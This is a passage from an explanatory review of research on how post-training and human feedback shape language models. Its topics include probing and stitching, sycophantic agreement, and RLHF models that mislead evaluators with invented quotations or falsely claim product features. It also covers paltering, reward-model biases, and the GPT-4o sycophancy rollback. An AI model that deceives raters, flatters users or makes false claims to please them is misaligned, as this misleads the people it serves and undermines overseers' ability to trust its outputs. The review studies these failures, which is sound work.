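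A further test suggests what went wrong in OLMo 2 and Apertus. In both base models, a probe trained on plain statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" got the negated ones backwards, with a d′ of −1.28 and −1.43. It had evidently learned to detect whether a city and a country belong together, regardless of the word "not". After supervised fine-tuning, a probe trained in the same way ranked the negated statements correctly, with a d′ of 0.69 and 3.05. Laubrock did not check whether the base models' answers matched the base-model probes statement by statement, but such a match would explain the negative d′ of the Apertus base model's answers. That model answered "False" almost every time, but usually favoured "False" less strongly when the statement was false.

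This result bears closely on the difference between pattern-matching and comprehension, because a model that relies on familiar pairs of words will fail when negation reverses the truth. Four of the models handled that reversal much better after post-training. Probes had already decoded the truth perfectly in the base models, so post-training only had to make the answers depend on it.

Post-training did much less for plain statements about a variety of facts. Better use of a representation can't supply facts the model lacks, and on these statements the probes reached only 1.8 to 2.3 in the base models. Most of the answers were already not far below that.

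Even a large gap doesn't guarantee an improvement. In a third task, the models judged whether hotel reviews came from real guests or from people paid to invent them. Probes reached at least 2.5, but no model's answers got above 0.86, before or after post-training. The base models had mostly treated positive reviews as genuine. Post-training largely removed this tendency in five of the six models, but only two became noticeably better at the task.

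### Where the change happens

To find out which layers were responsible, Laubrock used model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another. This usually works without any translation between a base model and its fine-tuned version, because both started from the same weights. For Apertus, which has 32 layers, stitching gave these results on the textbook summaries:

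| First 8 layers | Remaining 24 layers | d′ of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | 0.59 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | −0.50 |

Whether the model could tell the summaries apart depended on its early layers. It would have depended on the upper layers if post-training had changed only the final choice of words. The result was similar for OLMo 2, where the change was spread over roughly the first 14 layers.

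Both stitched versions of Apertus fall outside the range of the two original models, so joining the layers itself affects the results. Stitching shows which weights can account for the difference, but not exactly where the model computes it. The stitched models performed much like the originals on the plain statements about facts, where fine-tuning had hardly changed performance. This rules out general damage, though judgments near chance may be easier to disturb.

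For the negated statements, the important layers were in the middle. Apertus kept the whole improvement when its first 8 layers came from the base model, but lost most of it when the first 12 did and all of it when the first 16 did.

Activation patching also identified the relevant position in the prompt. A language model's activations at one token can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. When a text comes before the question about it, information from the text can therefore reach the answer only through the tokens after the text. Laubrock swapped activations between the base and fine-tuned versions at layer 16, either at the tokens of the text or at those after it.

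Swapping the text's activations made almost no difference to the authorship judgments. But when the Apertus base model received the fine-tuned model's activations at the tokens after the text, its d′ on the summaries fell from 0.43 to −0.42. The opposite swap raised the fine-tuned model's d′ from −0.04 to 0.41. So by the middle of the network, the two versions had drawn different information from the text to answer the question.

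Probe results were consistent with this. At the tokens of the text, a probe trained on either version of a model worked almost as well on the other. At the last token, where the model forms its answer, switching versions lowered the probe's d′ by 0.7 to 1.9 points on average in the upper layers. In four of the six models, post-training also reduced what a newly trained probe could decode at that token for at least one set of texts, so some of the information had become harder to find there.

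The representation of the text itself also changed in some cases. In the lower layers of Apertus, the text's activations accounted for up to about half of the difference in authorship judgments, and sometimes more, depending on the layer and the direction of the swap. In OLMo 2, they accounted for none of it.

Fine-tuning changed how OLMo 2 handles negation more deeply. Replacing the base model's layer 12 activations for the statement with the fine-tuned model's, with no other change, produced 82% of the improvement. The share was still 75% when the question came after the statement, so the model could not have used the question when encoding the statement. Fine-tuning had taught OLMo 2 to encode negated statements in a form that the base model's upper layers could already use. The corresponding share never exceeded 45% in the three other models tested.

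Laubrock sees these results as partial support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, because post-training mostly changed how the models used information they already had. But the change began in the early layers and, in OLMo 2, improved the representation of a sentence, so "superficial" describes it poorly.

### Two thousand correct labels

None of this is clear evidence about human preferences. OLMo 2 and Apertus have published checkpoints from each stage of post-training, and their sensitivity on the textbook summaries fell during supervised fine-tuning. OLMo 2's sensitivity fell from −0.12 to −0.50 and ended at −0.44, while Apertus's fell from 0.43 to −0.04 and stayed there. The later stages, including preference training, changed it very little. One exception was a version of OLMo 3 that became worse at judging the chats only during DPO.

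The fine-tuning data may explain why one judgment got worse and the other better. A keyword search of the 939,344 conversations used to fine-tune OLMo 2 found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. Such a search can miss examples and can't show which ones caused a change, so Laubrock also ran a training experiment.

He fine-tuned copies of the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 ordinary conversations. Some copies were also trained on about 2,000 authorship judgments of German news texts, with either correct or random labels. Others were trained on judgments of the same texts' topics instead. The table gives each copy's d′ on the authorship question.

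| Test texts | Conversations only | Correct labels | Random labels | Topic judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New texts like those in training | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper passages | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Correct labels greatly improved the model's judgments of the newspaper passages and also of the textbook summaries, even though the summaries were a different kind of text and came from a different AI model. But the same labels made its judgments of the chats worse than chance. Practice at judging texts doesn't explain either effect, since practice at judging topics made little difference.

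To find out why, Laubrock trained a probe on the base model to recognise AI-written news, then applied it to the chats. The probe ranked the chats the wrong way round, and its scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the model trained on correct labels, compared with 0.04 for random labels. Classifiers that used only words or short strings of letters predicted the answers less well than the probe did. Training on correct labels seems to have connected the model's answers to a representation of AI-written news that the base model already had, and the connection persisted on the chats, where it was misleading.

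Every one of those labels was correct, so even expert human raters who never made a mistake could cause the same problem if they saw only one kind of text. But the experiment trained the model to imitate correct answers, not to learn from preferences between answers. It also did not reproduce the decline that followed OLMo 2's official fine-tuning, so the cause of that decline is still unknown.

### Agreeing with a user's mistake

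A user's opinion can also lead a model to give an answer that differs from what it represents. For example, a model may explain the Moon's phases correctly, then say the Earth's shadow causes them after the user says so. Researchers call this sycophantic agreement and often attribute it to training on human preferences. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines how it happens in three post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

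The researchers used multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly until the user named a wrong option, as in "I believe the answer is (B)". For comparison, they swapped the letters of two options without stating an opinion, so the model had to give a new letter for the same correct answer. At the last token of the prompt, they then replaced the activations in each altered version with those from the original question, one layer at a time.

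In Llama 3.1 8B, patching had almost no effect on the version with swapped letters until layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer. In the version with a stated opinion, patching began to restore the original answer at about layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the last token before the model retrieves its answer, and then influences which answer it retrieves.

A few attention heads carry most of this signal. Chen and colleagues selected questions on which the user's opinion always changed the answer, and patching four heads cut the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. Mostly the same heads were involved when the user described the wrong option without using any of its words, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element", so they can't simply be copying a letter or a name. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", the model relied on largely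 different heads, some of which seemed to suppress its original answer.

The researchers then looked for the same mechanism in the base version of Llama. The two versions shared seven of the ten heads that mattered most for the opinion and nine of the ten that mattered most for retrieving the answer. The researchers measured each head's effect on a scale where 0 means patching the head does nothing and 1 means patching it fully restores the original answer.

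| Ten strongest heads of each kind | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying the opinion | 0.051 | 0.116 |
| Retrieving the answer | 0.117 | 0.118 |

Post-training more than doubled the effect of the attention heads that carry the opinion but barely changed answer retrieval. Some of the difference between the models may come from the input format, because the base model received plain text and the post-trained model received a chat.

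Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, tested six pairs of base and post-trained models with several misleading cues, including a user's suggestion and a worked example with the wrong label. The measured effect of post-training depended on the prompt format. When both versions read plain text, post-training made four of the six models less likely to give in to the cues. In chat format, post-training seemed to make four of the six more likely to give up a correct answer, but most base models can barely answer questions in that format, so they have few correct answers to give up.

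They also found that a base model needs little training to follow such cues in a chat. After training on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a misleading cue, the Llama base model followed misleading cues at least as often as a version fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Even 200 coding examples had nearly the same effect. Sycophantic agreement can therefore be a side effect of learning the chat format, without any rater rewarding it.

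Gupta and colleagues compared Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models before and after a final round of reinforcement learning, which followed DPO. The cues had a stronger effect after this round in 12 of 13 tests. The rewards came from automatic checks, so human preferences can't have caused this increase directly. Because the comparison starts after DPO, it doesn't show how much preference training had already contributed.

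Removing the mechanism would also make the model benefit less from correct suggestions. When the researchers cut a small Gemma model's attention to the user's suggestion to a tenth of its normal level, they removed 75% of the mistakes added by wrong suggestions, but also 76% of the accuracy added by correct ones. Reasoning before answering was more selective, at least in arithmetic, where the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 could work out the answer. The rate at which it gave in fell from 84% to 10% in arithmetic, but only from 92% to 64% on questions that mostly tested knowledge.

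## What human judges reward: rater studies, preference data and a released system

Much of the training behind those results used automatic rewards, ordinary example answers or labels from a program, so researchers have to study the raters to find out what human ratings encourage. In the three-answer example, training on approval eventually favoured convincing errors because raters approved them slightly more often than correct answers. Something similar can happen with real people and models, although the best-known experiment is weaker evidence for this than its title suggests.

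### More approval, but no more correct answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) asked people to judge answers a model gave before and after training. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem. Both tasks have known solutions, so the researchers could check whether the answers people approved were correct.

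They trained two versions of the reading model, a Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. One version learned from a task-specific reward model, fitted to human judgments of similar answers and arguments. The other learned from a general reward model, fitted to votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies. There were too few human ratings to fit a reward model for programming, so they rewarded the programming model if its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This imitated human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, but no one rated the model's programs during training.

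The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The readers had the passage in front of them and three minutes per answer. The students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers approved |
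|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers hardly changed in any of the three cases. Each reading question had two options, so random guessing would have made half the verdicts wrong. After the task-specific training, the readers got more than half wrong.

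Carelessness doesn't explain the result, because readers used their full three minutes with both versions and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. A few easily misled evaluators can't account for it either, since 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes with the trained model.

Before training, the reading model often undermined its own wrong answers, for example by defending one option at the start and the other at the end. After training, it argued more consistently and invented better evidence. In an answer about open-access journals, it made up quotations with precise economic figures, and the evaluator cited those figures as a reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, which forced evaluators to rely on tests. One faulty program passed all four tests an evaluator wrote but only 26.8%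 of the official ones.

In a comparison run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness, and people judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness went up, so the training method could improve it when the reward measured it. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the share of wrong answers that people approved grew much less than in the main experiment. The reading model's arguments were generally unconvincing because the training did not reward good ones, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

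### What the model was able to read

Other researchers later tried to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its published code. During training, the reading model received only the first 482 tokens of each passage, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o rated this excerpt as too short to determine the answer to most questions. When the researchers repeated the training, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Even before reinforcement learning, the published model answered "B" to 88.5% of questions.

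The reward models' input did not include the passage. The paper's appendix lists the task-specific reward model's input as the question, the options, the chosen answer and the argument. Without the passage, a reward model can't check a claim about the story, so it can only score how plausible the argument sounds.

Because of these problems, the experiment has little value as a test of comprehension. A model can't learn to understand a story it hasn't read, so its flat accuracy isn't evidence that human judgments fail to improve understanding.

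The critics reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer model that could read whole passages and reason before answering. They also gave the reward model the passages, and accuracy now rose with the reward. When they again cut the passages short for the newer model and hid them from the reward model, accuracy was much lower but still didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text alone therefore doesn't explain the original decline, but the critics did not separate the effect of the newer model from that of written reasoning.

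Wen and colleagues replied that many developers shorten texts to save computing power, and that hiding the passage imitates raters who have no time to check a long source. Such raters exist, but the paper presented its training as standard practice and did not discuss these restrictions, which make that training much more likely to reward a persuasive guess.

Some of the findings still hold. Human evaluators who could consult the passage approved more wrong answers after the training, and the critics didn't repeat that part of the experiment. The programming result also seems more reliable. The code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but even the critics doubted that this explained most of the effect. The experiment is good evidence that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate when its reward depends on a weak check, but it can't show how often ordinary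 RLHF does this.

The researchers also tested whether a probe could detect the trained model's faulty programs. The same kind of probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. On the RLHF model it did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that the model didn't represent its programs as faulty, which would leave the probe nothing to detect. The probe was also trained only on a "yes" and a "no" to the question of whether the AI is helpful, so it could have missed a representation of the error.

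Preference training does not always make a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) measured how texts on ten political questions changed the attitudes of 835 people. Fine-tuning a model on persuasive arguments increased its effect by 0.30 standard deviations. Further preference training, on pairs of arguments where the preferred one had changed people's minds more, added only 0.03. This stage used stored pairs and a very low learning rate, so stronger training might have had a larger effect. The study also measured changes of opinion, whereas Wen and colleagues measured whether people noticed mistakes.

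### A shop assistant that has the facts

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested models that did have the information they needed. In a simulated online shop, a customer chooses between three products and requires a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. Only the chatbot can see a table of the products' features. The researchers varied whether the table listed the required feature as present, absent or unspecified for the cheapest product. They recorded how often the chatbot claimed that this product had the feature, before and after RLHF aimed at customer satisfaction.

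| What the table says about the feature | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 76.5% → 94.5% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 22.3% → 79.1% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 18.8% → 70.9% |

After training, both models' answers usually matched what customers wanted to hear. The first row shows why a single accuracy figure could mislead, since this training would look like an improvement on a test that included only products with the feature.

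To find out whether the models had become confused about the facts, Liang and colleagues compared each claim with what they call the model's belief. They asked the model a separate multiple-choice question about the feature and took the probability it gave to the answer. Their index is

1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the belief, from 0 to 1, and the claim, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". If the claims follow the beliefs closely, the index is near 0. If they are unrelated, it is near 1. The researchers call this the Bullshit Index, after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech without regard for truth.

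Suppose a model's beliefs about four products are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims the feature for only the first two, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it also claims the feature for the third, r falls to 0.65 and the index rises to 0.35. A model that always claims the opposite of what it believes also gets an index near 0, because its claims still depend on its beliefs, but its r is negative, while an honest model's is positive. If a model claims every product has the feature, r is undefined.

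RLHF raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that this was mostly because the models stopped reporting the truth, not because they became less able to represent it. If so, training changed the models' outputs and left their internal representations largely intact.

That is probably right, but calling the measure "belief" overstates it. A multiple-choice probability is itself an answer, and post-training can change such answers without changing what a model represents. For instance, it often makes probabilities more extreme and can add a preference for one option. A gap between two kinds of answer shows that the model is inconsistent, but to show that it represented the missing feature correctly while claiming otherwise, researchers would need a probe, and activation patching to test whether the represented fact still affected the claim.

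(The paper's index values for two GPT-4o models also need checking. It gives one model a correlation of −0.48 and an index of 0.952, but by the formula the index should be 0.52. This doesn't affect the comparison before and after RLHF.)

Liang and colleagues also used an AI judge to check the chatbots' replies for misleading language. One type was paltering, which means saying something true in order to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering became 57.8 points more common after RLHF, and its association with bad purchases nearly doubled in strength. But people who labelled the same kinds of language agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict, although the AI judge matched their majority verdict 70% to 90% of the time.

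A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, supplied the ratings that trained these chatbots, with no human raters involved. The chatbots came from *RLHS*, an earlier paper by much of the same team (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Llama simulated a customer who had talked to two shops' chatbots and picked the more satisfactory service. It was given the customer's needs but not the table of features, so it had no direct way to penalise a false claim.

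The researchers checked this stand-in against people on ten scenarios, with 30 participants for each. The majority agreed with the model's choice all ten times, which is encouraging but still compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 74%. It therefore remains doubtful whether this should be called "human feedback", even though the algorithms were standard.

### Rating the result instead of the conversation

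*RLHS* addresses this problem by collecting the rating later. After the conversation, the simulated customer decides what to buy. A language model then simulates the outcome, including whether the product has the required feature, and the customer rates the service only after that. Provided the outcome is independent of what the chatbot said, a false promise can no longer raise the rating by raising the customer's hopes.

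Suppose a television is worth 1 to a customer if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't. After an honest answer from a chatbot, the customer thinks there is a 30% chance that it does, so the expected value of buying it is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. A false assurance raises the customer's estimate to 90% and the expected value to 0.8, so a customer who rates the chatbot on the spot will rate the false assurance higher. If the television lacks 8K, the purchase is worth −1 whatever the chatbot said, and a later rating can reflect that.

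Liang and colleagues tested two versions of Llama 3 8B on 200 real people, who had to make similar purchases with a chatbot's help. One version was trained on simulated ratings given immediately and the other on simulated ratings given in hindsight. The real benefit in the table is −1 for a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

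| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the chat, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The most useful human evidence in either paper is that people gave the two chatbots almost the same rating straight after the chat, although one was much worse for them. A developer who relied on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest version.

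Hindsight ratings can still miss false statements if customers learn only about the product they bought. In one conversation, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings said that only the $950 model had them, though a $770 model did too. The customer got a suitable machine and would probably never discover that the statement was false.

On a set of hallucination tests outside shopping, the original model averaged 44%, the version trained on immediate ratings 43% and the one trained on hindsight ratings 50%. The last model therefore seems to have learned something about reporting facts that carried over to other questions. But hindsight makes human ratings more like automatically checked rewards, because raters judge partly by the outcome. It suits subjects where mistakes have visible results. A shopper soon finds out whether a television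 has a feature, while someone who accepts the Earth's-shadow explanation of the Moon's phases may never see a consequence that shows it is wrong.

### Length, layout, confidence and favourite words

People's preferences also depend on features that have little to do with accuracy, of which length is the best documented. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a model trained on Stack Exchange users' upvotes learned to write longer, lower-quality answers. They also cite evidence that people approve of flawed answers when they are wordy, sound confident or agree with the user.

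The operators of Chatbot Arena estimated the effects of length and layout by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B + γ × difference in style)

Here γ measures how much a difference in style affects votes when two models are equally good. In their 2024 analysis, which expressed style differences in standard deviations, γ was about 0.25 for length and 0.03 or less for headings, lists and bold type. An answer one standard deviation longer than usual relative to its rival would therefore win about 56% of the time instead of 50%. After adjustment for style, some small models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers fell in the ranking, and others rose.

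Such a correction can remove too much. A longer answer about the Moon's phases may be better because it explains where the Sun is, but the formula treats useful length and padding alike. ODIN, a 2024 method, corrects for length during training. It gives the reward model two outputs, one meant to capture the effect of length and the other to capture the remaining aspects of quality, and uses only the second to train the language model. This nearly removed the link between reward and length, but developers have to know in advance which feature is the problem.

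Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, studied a reward model trained partly on Anthropic's public collection of 160,800 human choices between dialogues. They used GPT-4 Turbo to tag each dialogue for 19 features, such as harmlessness and eloquence, then used a regression to estimate how many points each feature added to the reward, holding the others constant.

Harmlessness added 2.09 points and eloquence 0.81. Eloquence still mattered substantially, since a lead of 0.81 means a 69% chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry formula. But an earlier version of the reward model, not yet trained on Anthropic's data, added 1.40 points for eloquence and subtracted 0.85 for harmlessness. Training on the new human choices made the reward model depend less on eloquence and more on what the data were meant to teach. More human judgments therefore do not necessarily make surface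 features more important.

Even after this training, the reward model scored the answer people rejected above the one they chose in 26% of pairs. Some of these disagreements may be the raters' mistakes. Where the reward model disagreed with people both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo chose the same answer as people only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where the reward model agreed with them both times. But two language models can share a bias, and Revel and colleagues attribute part of the problem to ambiguous pairs. Rewriting dialogues in a more positive tone made the reward model more likely to disagree with people.

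Human judges may also reward individual words. Many readers have noticed that chatbots overuse words like "delve" and "intricate". Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether human feedback is responsible. They gave a small Llama 3.2 base model and its post-trained version the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts and had both continue them. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's continuations and 51.4 times in the post-trained model's. "Underscore", as a verb, rose from 4.3 to 124.9.

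This comparison covers all of Meta's post-training, so the researchers also ran an experiment with raters. They generated many versions of the same abstracts and made 30 pairs of similar length, in which one version had far more of the words the post-trained model overused. They left out "delve" and other notorious examples to keep raters from recognising AI writing. They recruited 400 people in countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, because companies often hire raters in the Global South. After they removed careless responses, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices favoured the version with more of the overused words.

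Training can amplify a small preference like this. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 52.4% corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.1. In the reweighting formula for RLHF, with β = 0.1, that difference would turn two equally common versions of the same medical content into a split of about 72% to 28%.

However, the evidence for the preference is weaker than it looks. The main test gave a significant result but treated every choice as independent, although each person made as many as 20. A second analysis allowed for differences between people and between pairs, but it tested whether the share choosing the wordier version was above zero, when no preference would mean a share of 50%. With the same standard error, a test against 50% gives z ≈ 1.5, which is not statistically significant. When the wordier version contained "nuanced", only 46.6% chose it. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word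 may have stood out too much. Their results fit the idea that human feedback encourages certain words, but they don't establish it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, is the clearest public case in which users' approval seems to have made a released model worse. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI said it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

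In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, posted on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, newer data and an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

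A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point less than a frank one on the main reward but 1.5 points more on the thumbs-up reward. If the main reward counts for 70% of the total, the flattering answer is 0.25 points behind. If it counts for 50%, the same scores put the flattering answer 0.25 points ahead.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because they resembled the reward. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy. The company gave the users' positive response more weight than the testers' concerns and later called this the wrong decision. Ratings in the shopping study had the same weakness, since customers liked the misleading chatbot just as much until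 they learned the outcome.

This single case shows that this kind of failure can reach a very widely used product and that a company can overlook it. How much the thumbs-up data contributed is unclear, because the explanation is OpenAI's own early assessment and the company did not publish a comparison in which it removed one change at a time. Users who tap a button also differ from paid raters, who have instructions and time to check an answer.

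The episode provides little evidence about comprehension. Before withdrawing the update, OpenAI changed the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives with each conversation, which it said reduced much of the harm. If new instructions could do that, the model must still have been able to give franker answers, and the update had most likely changed when it gave them.

### Giving judges more to go on

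Many of these failures depend on what the judge can see, so research on helping judges has concentrated on giving them better evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two models argued for opposite answers to questions from the same reading dataset that Wen and colleagues used. The human judges couldn't read the passage, but they could see which of the debaters' quotations came from it. They chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Wen and colleagues trained their task-specific reward model on verdicts from this project, but the model had neither the passage nor the judges' aids.

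An earlier study with the same dataset, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), found no benefit from a shorter exchange of arguments. Whether debate helps depends on details such as judges' ability to verify a quotation and the other side's chance to answer a misleading point.

Another approach is to show the judge a written critique. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) trained a model to point out mistakes in code. The model found more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported problems that weren't there. People working with the model found a similar number of bugs to the model alone and reported fewer false problems. Fan and colleagues' step-by-step checks could supply similar critiques for mathematics, but the researchers tested them on benchmarks, not as an aid to human raters.

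Wen and colleagues point out that most research on assisted judging has not tested the subtle, misleading errors that training on approval can produce. A critic that catches ordinary mistakes may miss a flawed argument that another model has learned to make convincing. The fairest test would train two copies of a model on the same questions, one with ratings from assisted judges and the other with ratings from unassisted judges. Different evaluators would then check both models' answers against known solutions, including on reworded questions.

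Expertise has similar limits. The mathematicians who scored proofs for DeepSeekMath-V2 could recognise a gap that most raters would miss, but Laubrock's fine-tuning experiment showed that even perfectly correct labels can teach a rule that fails on another kind of text. If an astronomer marks only explanations of the Moon's phases, a model can learn not to attribute the phases to the Earth's shadow. The shadow does cause lunar eclipses, but the model might avoid that explanation for them too. The astronomer would have to ask about eclipses as well to find out.
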